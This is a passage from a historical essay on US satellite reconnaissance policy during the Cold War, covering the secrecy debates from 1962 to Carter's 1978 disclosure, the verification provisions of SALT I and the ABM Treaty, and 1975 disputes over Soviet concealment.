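| Cost of interfering, *k* | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff per round if both tolerate | 7 | −0.5 |
| Payoff in a round when it alone interferes | 9 | 3 |
| Payoff per round if both interfere | −1 | −1 |
| Lowest *d* at which it tolerates | 0.2 | about 0.88 |

The arrangement lasts only if both states tolerate satellites, so it depends on the closed country's higher threshold. At a *d* of 0.5, the open country would tolerate them but the closed one would interfere. At 0.9, both would tolerate them.

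The closed country loses half a point in every round of tolerance and would prefer that nobody had satellites. It tolerates them because it would lose more from mutual interference. A government in that position could denounce reconnaissance and still leave the satellites alone without contradicting itself, much as Moscow did.

The game leaves out a good deal. Real governments can answer interference with a protest or a limited reprisal, and the French newspaper story shows that they may not know whether interference has occurred. Nobody has measured *b* or *c* for either superpower. The formula is useful mainly for working out which changes would make tolerance easier or harder to keep.

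### A pessimistic view from 1970

*Interference with US Satellites*, a National Reconnaissance Office paper of 17 June 1970, took up the same question and argued that Moscow had accepted only the systems it knew about. Tacit acceptance could extend no further, because a government cannot knowingly tolerate a satellite whose abilities it does not understand. In the game, Moscow had accepted a certain level of *c*, and news of a much better satellite would raise it.

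The United States was introducing better satellites at the time. In the same month as the paper, it launched the first Rhyolite, which was built to intercept telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Hexagon, with its four film capsules, was a year away. In October 1969, Captain John Meceda, an officer at the National Reconnaissance Office, had written that if a treaty let each side object to any change in the other's satellites, the first Hexagon would bring a Soviet challenge. Ordinary technical progress could upset an arrangement that rested on existing practice, even if neither side meant to break it.

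The paper's second argument was that Moscow, like the closed country in the table, gained less from the arrangement than Washington did. American newspapers, budgets and congressional hearings revealed much of the kind of information that the United States could get about the Soviet Union only from photographs. The office's earlier *Assessment* contains a similar worry, that the Soviets might turn against satellites because they thought the Americans depended on them more. The argument is plausible, but American officials could not easily judge how much Soviet leaders valued their own satellite pictures. Moscow kept paying for a large programme, which suggests that its *b* was substantial.

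Finally, the paper argued that a government could always disclose later, but could not undo a public disclosure if the reaction was bad. This is a sound reason to wait when nobody knows how a rival will react. But it applies equally every year, so by itself it gives a government no basis for deciding when to stop waiting. The argument also leaves out the drawbacks of silence, which officials had been complaining about for most of a decade.

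### The rules of 1962

The policy the paper defended dated from the summer of 1962. Kennedy's order of 26 May, National Security Action Memorandum 156, had led to the Committee on Satellite Reconnaissance Policy, under U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department, with members from the Defense Department, the CIA, NASA, the National Reconnaissance Office and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Rusk sent Kennedy the committee's *Report on Political and Informational Aspects of Satellite Reconnaissance Policy* on 2 July. Kennedy accepted its recommendations after a National Security Council meeting on 10 July, in a decision known as NSC Action 2454.

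The committee knew that it could not hide the programme's existence from Moscow, but it worried that Soviet leaders would "feel compelled for reasons of prestige to react very strongly" if the United States challenged them with an official public statement on so sensitive a subject. A Soviet premier could ignore a story in an American magazine, but if he ignored an announcement by the president that the United States was photographing Soviet missile bases, he would appear to have agreed to it. In the recent U-2 affair, Khrushchev had demanded an apology from Eisenhower only once the flights were public knowledge.

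The committee therefore told American officials to defend satellite reconnaissance in principle while saying as little as possible about their own programme. If the Soviets tried to outlaw reconnaissance, the United States would argue openly that observation from space was legitimate, but it would not disclose its programme's status, extent, effectiveness or operating details. Officials were to avoid the word "reconnaissance" where they could and speak of "observation" or "photographic" satellites. They would describe every military launch in the same general terms, without giving its specific mission. The Defense Department had begun doing this in March 1962 with a directive that classified the details of all its space programmes, because hiding only the spy satellites would have shown which ones they were.

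Allies and some neutral governments would hear more, but only by word of mouth, so that the Soviet bloc could not get "usable evidence" of an official admission. The committee also wanted no publicity for American work on anti-satellite weapons, and it required White House approval for any test. It urged officials to spread the idea that attacking another country's spacecraft in peacetime was illegal.

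These rules affect two terms of the game. Silence kept *c* down by sparing Soviet leaders a public humiliation, and the campaign against interference raised *k* by increasing the blame an attacker could expect. In the invented example, if public embarrassment raised the closed country's *c* from 4.5 to 5, its threshold would reach 1, and it would have no reason to go on tolerating the satellites, however patient it was.

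### The case for saying more

Richard Leghorn had argued in April 1959 that secrecy would have the opposite effect. He had helped develop the idea of reconnaissance from aircraft and satellites, and he now ran Itek, the company that built Corona's camera. According to Richelson's summary of his memorandum, Leghorn wrote that secrecy had led people to see the satellites as espionage, the "worst possible" context for a programme open to political attack. He wanted an "imaginative political action program" to change how other countries saw it. If he was right, silence raised *c* by making the photographs look illicit, and it lowered *k* by giving an attacker a better excuse.

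*Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* (Richelson, 2007) reports that some of Kennedy's advisers made the same point to him and that he chose secrecy anyway. The committee of 1962 conceded part of the argument, complaining that the security rules prevented American diplomats from explaining themselves and risked leaving the United States alone on points "better understood by our enemies than by our friends". But a government can make spying look respectable only if other governments will agree in public, and the committee doubted that enough of them would.

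Officials studied whether to disclose the use of reconnaissance satellites in 1963, 1964, 1968 and 1972, according to *NSAM 156 Committee*, a one-page timeline from the National Reconnaissance Office. Admitting that the United States used these satellites, without giving any detail about them, became known as the "fact of".

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, asked for a study of whether to tell the Soviets what American satellites could do. That June the CIA objected to releasing even mapping data that might have made observation from space seem more normal. A year later Adrian Fisher of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed an international body to store, and perhaps interpret, photographs from both superpowers. At a meeting on 17 June 1964, officials set aside the idea of approaching Khrushchev and agreed only to publish a RAND Corporation study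 based on unclassified sources. They also delayed an article on satellites that Gilpatric was planning for the *New York Times*.

Secrecy also caused trouble inside the government. In January 1962, an official at the centre that interpreted the photographs complained that the rules kept Strategic Air Command from learning about a new Corona camera, so its analysts could not prepare for the pictures. In 1966, a State Department representative argued for classifying the satellites' existence as an ordinary secret instead of keeping it in a special compartment. He said so many people without clearance already knew about the satellites that one of them was likely to say something foolish in public. The other agencies on the committee that chose the satellites' targets disagreed.

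A May 1967 memorandum, which Richelson attributes to a CIA official, listed the president among those whose public statements had compromised the programme. It proposed that the United States admit to having cameras that could pick out objects 3 to 10 feet across, while implying that it needed nothing better. Civilian agencies could then have used those cameras' pictures, and the sharper cameras would have stayed secret.

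Richelson found that officials usually rejected such proposals on the ground that the risks of change outweighed the benefits. Sometimes they hardly examined the risks. In November 1961 a State Department official suggested showing the Soviets a Corona photograph, and a CIA security officer replied that this would do "grievous damage". His only evidence, as Richelson points out, was how hard the government had worked to keep the photographs secret.

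### Civilian satellites and an open inspector

The most persistent pressure on the policy came from civilian science. In the mid-1960s NASA and the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior began planning Earth-resources satellites to photograph crops, forests and minerals. NASA planned to limit the pictures to a resolution of about 60 feet. The National Reconnaissance Office pointed out that the first successful Corona mission, in August 1960, had no finer resolution, yet its film had shown missile sites and airfields.

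Its *Assessment of the Confrontation Risk* predicts that releasing poor pictures would not reassure anyone, because many people would guess that the United States was hiding better ones. Scientists would ask for sharper images, and contractors would gladly supply them. Once foreign governments understood how much a camera could show, they would camouflage their activities or demand that the flights stop. Moscow might then find it worthwhile to join them. Officials already screened astronauts' photographs, and had withheld one of an air base in Texas because viewers could count the aircraft in it.

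The State Department took a calmer view in 1966. It agreed that civilian pictures would make people more aware of military ones, but thought careful planning could usually contain the effects, especially if other countries shared the scientific and economic benefits. It did not think the civilian programmes were needed to make reconnaissance legitimate, since most governments already tolerated it.

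Moscow disliked the publicity too. In December 1969 the Soviet ambassador privately pleaded against a UN resolution on Earth-resources satellites. One plea cannot show how Soviet leaders weighed the issue, but it is consistent with the Soviet press never printing Khrushchev's remarks or similar ones by his son-in-law, Aleksei Adzhubei. American security rules cannot explain why the Soviet press left those remarks out, so the Soviet government must have had its own reasons for keeping quiet, at home as well as abroad.

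The approach of arms control talks made silence harder to maintain. In 1969 the State Department wanted to base an agreement on each side's own means of observation, which in practice meant mostly satellites. According to the National Reconnaissance Office, State proposed to lower the classification of the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance to Secret, tell the Soviets that these means included satellites, give NATO general information about the American position, and brief Congress.

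NASA offered a way to avoid the admission. In mid-May 1969 its administrator, Thomas Paine, sent the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency a top-secret plan for "an open satellite system" that would be used only to verify compliance with a treaty. Neither government would have to reveal anything about its existing satellites. If a secret satellite discovered a violation, the United States could base its public complaint on the open one. Paine also had an institutional motive, because people could question at the time whether NASA was still necessary, according to a Space Review article on the plan.

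The government rejected the plan. The plan had an obvious weakness, because the open satellite could provide cover for a complaint only if it could plausibly have seen the violation. That would have required a camera nearly as good as the secret ones, which would have shown the world roughly what they could do. The superpowers instead signed treaties in 1972 that referred to "national technical means" and did not mention satellites.

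The wording satisfied both governments but not everyone in Washington who had to defend the agreements. On 8 June 1972 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, urged Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, to admit publicly that the satellites existed. Laird said this was already widely known, and that admitting it would help persuade Congress that the United States could catch the Soviets cheating. Two of Kissinger's aides advised against it, and within days Kissinger decided to keep the policy unchanged.

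### Carter's announcement

William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, raised the matter again in 1974. He wrote that officials who faced questions about arms control had to either break the security rules or appear evasive. James Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, replied that the country had little to gain from disclosure and much to lose. In 1976 Colby's successor, George Bush, asked President Gerald Ford to declassify the "fact of" without announcing it, so that officials could confirm it when they had to. Ford's administration decided against it.

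President Jimmy Carter changed the policy for the reason Laird had given. His administration was negotiating a second strategic arms agreement, SALT II, and needed to convince people who, in the words of a State Department memorandum, "want SALT but worry about Soviet cheating". Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, pushed hardest for disclosure. A committee of senior officials recommended it on 20 September 1978, and Carter approved it the next day. Stansfield Turner, the Director of Central Intelligence, advised him not to draw attention to the change. Turner also worried about the coming trial of William Kampiles, a former CIA employee who had sold Soviet intelligence the manual for the newest American reconnaissance satellite.

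To prepare, the administration drew up procedures for notifying the Soviet government, told NATO allies in advance, planned for trouble at the UN and wrote answers to 31 questions that reporters might ask. On 1 October 1978, in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center, Carter acknowledged that the United States photographed the Earth from satellites for purposes such as checking compliance with arms control agreements.

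Two weeks after the announcement, the State Department reviewed the response in Congress, the American public, the Soviet Union, allied countries, the foreign press and the UN, and found none of the harm some officials had feared. Robert Rosenberg of the National Security Council staff called the reaction "very good" compared with what opponents of disclosure had forecast. A November memorandum for Turner also reported no adverse reaction. It added that the CIA had correctly predicted that the announcement would fail in its purpose of relieving public concern about SALT.

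The reaction is weak evidence that silence had been unnecessary in 1962. By 1978 both sides had photographed each other for 16 years, and treaties had protected their satellites from interference for six. The announcement did not surprise Moscow, and it covered only photography. The US government did not admit that its satellites intercepted signals until 1996. When it considered doing so in 1995, State Department analysts worried about the reaction in Australia, Britain and Germany, where the ground stations were.

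The calm Soviet reaction in 1978 is stronger evidence against Kissinger's decision to stay silent. By June 1972 the treaties had been signed, the satellites were already an open secret, and the Soviets had as much to lose from a quarrel as they did six years later. The best defence of his caution is that the agreements were only weeks old and the Senate had not yet approved the ABM Treaty, so even a brief Soviet outburst could have done serious damage. That argument would have justified a delay of months, but the silence lasted six more years.

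In 1962 the risk was greater, because Moscow was campaigning against spy satellites at the UN and American officials feared that it might soon be able to attack them. Khrushchev tolerated the satellites in private, which suggests that he might have let an American announcement pass, but he refused to have that tolerance reported at home, which suggests that he would have found an announcement awkward. Silence was an easy precaution against a Soviet reaction that nobody could predict. Washington never tried openness, so nobody can say whether the satellites would have survived without silence.

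## How SALT I and the ABM Treaty protected satellite monitoring

When Kissinger decided in June 1972 to keep silent about the satellites, two agreements already protected them. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had signed both in Moscow on 26 May, concluding the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for those missiles. In each agreement, both sides promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of verification, which included satellites.

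### Things large enough to count

Under the ABM Treaty, each side could defend only two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each area had a radius of 150 kilometres and could hold at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, which made them of little use for defending the interior. The treaty banned ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers.

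The Interim Agreement, which was meant to last five years, barred both sides from starting new silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and capped the number of launchers on submarines. A side could build more submarine launchers, up to a ceiling, if it dismantled older launchers. The State Department (1972) gave the numbers in the letter that submitted both agreements to Nixon.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
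|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers in May 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers before any exchange | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |
| ABM launchers at the two permitted areas | 200 | 200 |

The Soviet ICBM figure, which includes silos still under construction, is an American estimate. The agreement gives no total for ICBMs and only forbids new construction after 1 July 1972. The United States could accept a freeze at an unstated number because it had already counted the silos by satellite.

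Satellites could monitor silos well because silos are large, take a long time to build and do not move. Scoville (1974), a former senior CIA official, noted in *The Role of Technology in Covert Intelligence Collection* that satellites could also measure silos, which mattered because the two sides had agreed not to enlarge existing ones by more than 10 to 15 percent. He thought that a state could hide only what it kept permanently underground or inside an innocent-looking building, and that it could rarely do this.

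A freeze also requires confidence that nothing new has appeared anywhere, which is harder to confirm than the existence of one silo. American analysts believed they could do this by 1968, when an intelligence report stated flatly that the Soviets had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year. According to a CIA history quoted in The Space Review, the analysts were sure that Corona would have photographed any new complex.

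Missiles on mobile launchers would have been much harder to count, so the American delegation wanted to ban mobile ICBMs. The Soviets refused, arguing that neither side had any. On 20 May, six days before the signing, the Americans withdrew the proposal and declared that they would regard any deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

### From inspectors to satellites

The United States had already used satellites to help check Soviet compliance with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The US Air Force's Vela satellites could detect the flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere or in space. Seismic instruments also provided evidence, as did aircraft that collected radioactive debris over international waters. Scoville writes that nobody ever questioned the legality of gathering this kind of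 information.

Counting a rival's missiles was more sensitive, and for more than 20 years Washington had said it would require inspectors on the ground. Moscow usually replied that inspection before complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), a paper by a RAND Corporation analyst, traces how the American position changed. By 1965, some of Washington's arms control specialists argued that the United States could check limits on launchers from outside the Soviet Union. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, then an Assistant Secretary of Defense, publicly suggested relying on "our own unilateral capability". After July 1968 the American government was privately willing to do without close inspection, but it kept asking for inspections until the Soviets refused outright in 1970.

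In 1962 Soviet diplomats condemned reconnaissance satellites as espionage. By 1970 the satellites also allowed the Soviet Union to sign an arms control agreement without admitting American inspectors to its missile bases.

The talks had opened in Helsinki in November 1969, and a third round ended there on 18 December 1970. A month later Major Harold Coyle, who followed the negotiations for the National Reconnaissance Office, recorded in a debriefing that the Soviets had shown a "desire to protect their own satellite capability". He also noted an implied understanding that neither side would interfere with the other's national means of verification or deliberately conceal things in ways that departed from its usual building practices. Coyle's note is an American interpretation of Soviet behaviour, but it is more direct evidence that Moscow valued its own satellite pictures than the size of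 the Soviet programme is.

In 1970 the Soviets made it plain that they distinguished permissible national means from espionage, but the only example of espionage they gave, informally, was the U-2. Perry points out that nobody established whether they objected to an aircraft in their airspace or to the detail in its photographs, and says the American delegation "did not inquire too closely". If the Soviets objected to the detail, then the Gambit satellite, whose pictures were about as sharp as the U-2's, might count as espionage too.

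### The three paragraphs

Article XII of the ABM Treaty has three short paragraphs. Article V of the Interim Agreement repeats them, changing only the name of the agreement.

Under paragraph 1, each party "shall use national technical means of verification at its disposal" to provide assurance of compliance, in a manner consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law". The text does not list the means or identify the principles, although the two governments had been arguing since 1962 about whether international law allowed reconnaissance from space. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) mentions only one instrument, radar, in connection with national technical means. Both sides agreed there not to deploy phased-array radars above a certain power, except for purposes that included tracking objects in space and serving as national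 technical means.

Officials on both sides knew that "national technical means" chiefly meant satellites. The State Department's letter used interference with "a satellite in orbit" as its example of what the treaty prohibited, which came close to the admission Kissinger refused to make that month. In September 1974 G. A. Trofimenko, a Soviet specialist on the United States, wrote in a Moscow journal that verification by national means was primarily verification by satellite. The Soviet delegation had itself relied on these means during the talks. When the Americans proposed naming each side's ABM test ranges, the Soviets replied on 5 May 1972 that national means already allowed each side to identify them.

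In paragraph 2, each party promises not to interfere with the other's national technical means "operating in accordance with paragraph 1". Damaging, blinding or jamming a satellite would clearly break this promise, but the text does not define interference. It leaves open whether the term includes shining a radar at a satellite or building a weapon that could destroy one. The State Department described the clause as a ban on intentional interference, but paragraph 2 does not include that qualification. Protection also depends on compliance with paragraph 1, so a government could claim that a satellite had lost its protection because its owner was using it unlawfully, or for something other than checking compliance with the treaty.

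Under paragraph 3, neither party may use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means", but this does not require changes in "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A shipyard that had always fitted out its submarines under a roof could continue to do so, while a new roof over a yard that had worked in the open would be suspect. But the agreements do not list the practices current in May 1972, so the two sides could disagree about whether a particular cover was old or new. The American delegation saw this danger for submarines, and on 20 May it stressed the importance Washington attached to applying Article V to "fitting out or berthing" them.

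### The sentence that Washington wanted

American officials also knew that paragraph 1 was vague. On 16 March 1972, Coyle wrote in the National Reconnaissance Office's *A Relevant Issue for SALT VII, Helsinki* that the negotiators had never specifically discussed what national means consisted of or which principles of law were generally recognized.

The Americans had planned to deal with this by reading a statement into the record of the talks. It would repeat the substance of paragraph 1 and add that the obligation "will not require changes from current operating practices and procedures" in using national technical means. Whatever the United States was doing in 1972 would then count as lawful. The statement began "It is agreed", although only the Americans were going to make it. Working-level Soviet officials had promised not to reply, and the Americans intended to treat their silence as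 consent.

On 2 February 1972 the Soviets changed their position. If the Americans read out the statement, the Soviet delegation would reply that Article XII was adequate as it stood, that states should use national means in a manner consistent with international law, and that if American use of these means was legal, paragraph 1 needed no clarification. The reply did not accuse the United States of anything, but it would have put that second "if" on record beside the American claim. Moscow was still keeping open the legal question that Hughes had described eight years earlier as a possible bargaining chip.

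The agencies in Washington disagreed about what to do:

| Agency | Position in March 1972 |
|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Get the Soviets to agree that current practices were legal, or make a one-sided statement if they would stay silent |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | State formally for the record that current practices were legal |
| State Department, CIA, Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Make no formal statement, but apply any statement to both agreements |

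Coyle reported the fear that without a statement the Soviets might later challenge the satellites, or the American listening posts in third countries. The fear was reasonable, but a statement that provoked the threatened reply could have made a challenge easier, because Moscow could then have cited a reservation it had recorded before signing. Without a statement, the law remained as uncertain as it had been for the past decade, during which the satellites had flown safely.

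The National Security Council was due to decide within days of Coyle's memorandum. The published *Agreed Statements* do not mention the legality of current monitoring, which suggests that the State Department, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency prevailed. The American sentence survived in the letter of 10 June, in which the State Department assured Nixon that paragraph 1 did not require changes from current operating practices and procedures. The letter recorded the American interpretation, to which the Soviets had not agreed. The treaty therefore expressly allows both sides to keep their existing building practices but gives no such assurance about their existing monitoring practices.

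### The Standing Consultative Commission

The two governments expected to disagree about ambiguous evidence, so under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty they set up the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), a private US-Soviet body for discussing compliance. They agreed to use it for the Interim Agreement as well. Until they had written the SCC's rules, the SALT delegations or ordinary diplomats would handle questions about compliance.

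According to the State Department, one side was supposed to raise a concern with the commission based on what its national technical means had detected, and the other could volunteer information to clear it up. The commission could also discuss interference with those means, concealment from them, procedures for dismantling old launchers, and amendments to the treaty. It had no inspectors, and neither side had to provide information.

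Even in private, a complaint could reveal how much a satellite could see. Perry notes that the United States could stop a violation only if it was willing to disclose that it knew about it. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had publicly asked whether such a disclosure was worth the damage to the intelligence source. Confidential meetings kept these details from newspapers and other governments, but not from the Soviets, who could make the most use of them.

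### How much the satellites had to catch

No American official could promise that satellites would detect every violation. The standard known as adequate verification requires only that a state detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, even if it misses smaller ones. *Space and Verification*, a later paper on American space policy, similarly says that the United States should be able to detect any violation that could change its relative strategic position in time to respond.

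Silos were easy to judge by this standard. Ten secret silos would have added less than 1 percent to the Soviet total. Several hundred might have mattered, but building them would have taken a long time, and the satellites would have passed over the sites repeatedly during construction.

Perry identified three assumptions behind American confidence. The first was that national technical means could provide conclusive evidence of a violation. The second was that the Soviets could not hide a build-up long enough or well enough to threaten the strategic balance. The third was that Moscow would not seriously try to cheat as long as it believed the first two. This third assumption makes the others more important, because a satellite can deter cheating without detecting it if the rival overestimates what the satellite can see. Conversely, Perry warned, even modest doubts about the first two assumptions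 could undermine the whole basis for American confidence.

He also thought that a state could gain almost as much by partly deploying a new weapon before anyone noticed as by completing the deployment in secret. A slow violation made up of small, ambiguous steps would be especially hard to answer, because a democracy would struggle to start an expensive arms build-up while its own analysts were still arguing about the evidence.

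### Warheads

Satellite photographs could show how many launchers a country had, but not how many warheads were on the missile inside a closed silo. With MIRVs, one missile carries several warheads, each aimed at its own target. A country that put three warheads on each of its 1,000 missiles would have 3,000 warheads without adding launchers. The Interim Agreement did not limit MIRVs, and the State Department confirmed in its letter that the United States could keep converting its silos and submarines for the new Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles.

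Flight tests gave the best evidence about MIRVs, because a missile carrying them releases several objects during the test. Soviet long-range missiles landed on the Kamchatka peninsula or in the Pacific, where the United States could track them from its own territory or from international waters. Scoville therefore considered intelligence on Soviet MIRV programmes easy to collect. By 1977 Perry had no doubt that national technical means could distinguish a missile with MIRVs from a similar one with a single warhead. In October 1972, however, Coyle thought that a MIRV ban would be hard to verify. The three views are compatible if the Soviets tested openly while tests were legal but might have disguised them under a ban.

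In the autumn of 1969, American officials tried to draft a test ban. One proposal would have forbidden the release of several objects in space while still permitting intelligence satellites. This was a problem for the National Reconnaissance Office because each of its photographic satellites released two or more film capsules. Colonel Lew Allen reported on 6 October that the office had tried and failed to write a definition that distinguished the capsules from warheads.

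Allen reviewed what an observer could measure. The most promising property was "beta", which indicates how well an object keeps its speed as it falls through the atmosphere. Film capsules had low betas and slowed down at high altitude, while warheads usually had high betas and slowed down much less. But a country could test a warhead with a low beta, and could give it almost any weight. Capsules and MIRVs also both used small rocket motors, and the time and place of release didn't distinguish them either. Allen concluded that none of these measurements was distinctive enough to make a ban verifiable. He added that a ban on manoeuvring in space would cause further trouble, because Corona and Gambit used small engines to adjust their orbits.

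A rule strict enough to catch a disguised MIRV test could therefore have outlawed the satellites that the United States needed to enforce the rest of the agreement. Other obstacles may have mattered more. The United States was already developing MIRVs for its Minuteman missiles, and Captain Meceda argued that a test ban would in practice stop only the American programme, since Congress would never pay for secret tests. The two governments left MIRVs for later negotiations.

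The officials preparing for the talks had other aims that they could not turn into workable limits. They wanted to cap the total weight a missile could carry, but Meceda noted that nobody had explained how to verify a cap. They also discussed banning either side from suppressing its telemetry, but Articles XII and V do not mention telemetry.

### The SA-5

Soviet air-defence missiles posed a different problem, because they were legal as long as they could not shoot down strategic missiles. American analysts had at first thought the SA-5 might be an ABM. By the late 1960s they had decided it was built to attack aircraft, but some in the American military still feared that the Soviets could upgrade it. Satellites could easily count SA-5 sites, but they were much less likely to show whether the Soviets had given an existing site better radars or interceptors.

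Sayre Stevens, a CIA official who worked on the question, later wrote that the fear that the Soviets could turn the SA-5 into an ABM came mainly from "defense technologists" outside the intelligence agencies. In June 1970, during the talks, he was at the American embassy in Austria when a Soviet official finally addressed it, saying that the Soviets would have to replace virtually every component of the SA-5 to make it an ABM. The official had an obvious interest in saying so, but the CIA had reached the same conclusion on its own, and Stevens thought the answer largely settled the matter.

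Article VI of the treaty bars both sides from giving air-defence missiles the ability to counter strategic missiles and from testing them "in an ABM mode". On 7 April 1972 the Americans gave examples of what they would count as such a test. These included firing an ABM interceptor from an air-defence launcher, flying an air-defence missile against a target that moved like a strategic missile, tracking such a target by radar during re-entry, and flying an air-defence missile to a height where no aircraft would be. These criteria were useful because radars and listening posts may detect a test, whereas photographs cannot show a missile's capability.

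The definition was a unilateral statement that the Soviets had not agreed to. The tests were also hard to detect. In August 1972 Allen, by now a general, wrote that an ABM disguised as an air-defence missile "poses difficult problems". Operational Soviet air-defence missiles often sent no telemetry when fired, so a test without telemetry would give the United States no grounds for protest. He expected photographs to help little unless analysts could recognize the buildings where nuclear warheads were kept.

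### The cost of checking

Planning for SALT helped preserve an American spy satellite program before the talks began. In the spring of 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled the program, Hexagon, to save money. Roland Inlow, a CIA official who had helped plan the talks, then wrote a series of papers pointing out that the American proposals depended on Hexagon's large-area photographs. The administration restored Hexagon and cancelled a manned reconnaissance station instead.

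On 30 October 1969 the National Reconnaissance Office estimated that monitoring an agreement might require, in the worst case, six Hexagon and six Gambit missions a year instead of the four of each it had planned. The extra missions would cost $96 million for Hexagon and $48 million for Gambit. The extra Hexagons would photograph built-up areas twice every six months to look for mobile ABMs, and the extra Gambits would check naval weapons every two months. The office also expected to spend another $8 million to $28 million on launching more of the small satellites that picked up signals from Soviet ABM radars.

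None of the increase in photographic missions took place:

| | Hexagon missions | Gambit missions |
|---|---|---|
| Annual plan in 1969 | 4 | 4 |
| Worst case for treaty monitoring | 6 | 6 |
| Launched in 1972 | 3 | 4 |
| Launched in 1973 | 3 | 3 |
| Launched in 1974 | 2 | 3 |
| Launched in 1975 | 2 | 2 |

Better satellites explain part of the difference, because they let the office do more with each mission. The final agreements were also easier to monitor than some of the options officials had considered in 1969. The figures do not prove that satellite coverage was sufficient. In April 1972 the office simulated its missions through 1975 and found that it could cover the treaty targets without more launches, but might have to neglect other targets in some circumstances.

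The office's own staff worried that negotiators expected too much. In January 1971 one officer wrote that Coyle needed to "temper the optimism" that all parties showed about the satellites. The following month Coyle complained that other agencies were speaking for the office about what its satellites could verify. The office asked to become a formal consultant to the verification working group so that it could correct such claims before they entered the American position. The record supports the optimists on silos and new ABM sites, but the sceptics had the better case on warheads and upgraded air-defence missiles, where Allen was still looking for a solution after the treaty had been signed.

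### A right to observe?

Scoville believed that in 1972 the Soviet Union had "sanctioned the right" of the United States to military information, as long as it used national technical means that did not violate international law. He thought satellite reconnaissance had become widely accepted as legal, because no other country had objected to it. The treaty's strongest support for his view is its statement that each side "shall use" national technical means. A government that had agreed to this would find it hard to argue later that every use of them was illegal.

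In *Breakout*, a draft RAND report from the mid-1970s for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Harris interpreted the articles much more narrowly, concluding that they protect national technical means only when a state uses them lawfully to verify these particular agreements. American satellites also gathered information for targeting nuclear weapons and following regional wars. Harris found virtually no legal duty that would stop the Soviets from selectively interfering with a satellite during this other work. Moscow could also revive its old argument that observation from space was legal but espionage was not. According to the draft, the best American satellite photographs had a resolution of about half a foot, against an estimated three feet for the Soviet ones. Harris asked at what point a sharper picture would become espionage.

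The limit on purpose matters less for attacks on satellites than Harris's reading suggests. A satellite may photograph a silo and an airfield on the same pass, so a state that destroys or permanently blinds it breaks paragraph 2, whatever else it was photographing. Harris's argument would mainly help a government that used jamming or another temporary method to block one kind of collection. The limit applies fully to concealment, because paragraph 3 left each side free to hide its tanks, aircraft and anything else the agreements did not restrict.

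The two articles barred each government from obstructing the other's checks on compliance. They also implied that some observation from outside was lawful, without defining how much. They did not grant a general right to observe, which Washington had failed to obtain even in a weaker version, a sentence about current practices. The articles still discouraged interference, because a government that attacked a satellite would now be breaking an agreement and giving its rival a reason to abandon the limits on missiles and defences.

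The protection could also end, because the Interim Agreement was due to expire after five years and either side could withdraw from either agreement on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The articles bound only the two superpowers, but some American monitoring equipment was in other countries. Receivers in Turkey, for example, collected signals from Soviet missile tests, and Scoville observed that the United States could keep using them only while it stayed on good terms with the Turkish government.

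## Disputes over concealment, encryption and anti-satellite weapons

During 1974 American analysts saw the Soviet Union covering up much more of its missile work. The 1972 ban on concealment exempted existing building practices, so the covers were not obviously a violation. Washington called a special session of the SCC to discuss them, along with several other suspicions. The session opened in Geneva on 28 January 1975 and lasted about two weeks.

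### Covers and shelters

Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 283* (1975) gave the American commissioner four examples of Soviet concealment. The Soviets had covered vehicles, missile sections and launch pads near missile test areas, and had hidden equipment at one test site under large tent-like structures. They had also built over a missile holding area at an ABM test centre and covered sections of submarine hull. The memorandum instructed the commissioner to ask them to stop, while making clear that the United States was not accusing them of a violation.

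A Pentagon paper attached to James Connor's *SALT Compliance* (1976), a White House memorandum, records the Soviet reply. The Soviets said that none of the examples broke either agreement, denied that concealment was growing, and pointed out that American submarine yards used covers too. While the talks continued, analysts in Washington found that some of the practices had stopped. In April 1975 they concluded that concealment was no longer growing, and the United States closed the discussion.

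The complaint may have worked, but the timing does not prove it. American officials linked some of the covers to flight tests of a new mobile missile, so the Soviets may have removed them because a round of tests had ended. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study from a conservative think tank, noted that concealment could continue even if it stopped expanding. Moscow could also defend its shipyard covers by saying that the practice predated the agreements. The State Department maintained that none of the covers had prevented the United States from checking compliance. That was enough for adequate verification, at least of agreements that mainly limited launchers and missile defences.

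The Soviets had a similar complaint about the shelters placed over American missile silos. They first raised it through diplomats in 1973 and brought it to the SCC in January 1975. Crews working on Minuteman silos used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet until 1972, then switched to prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet while they strengthened the silos. Between four and twelve of the larger shelters stood over silos at any time, each for 10 days to four weeks. The figures come from a State Department report reprinted in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the record of a secret hearing.

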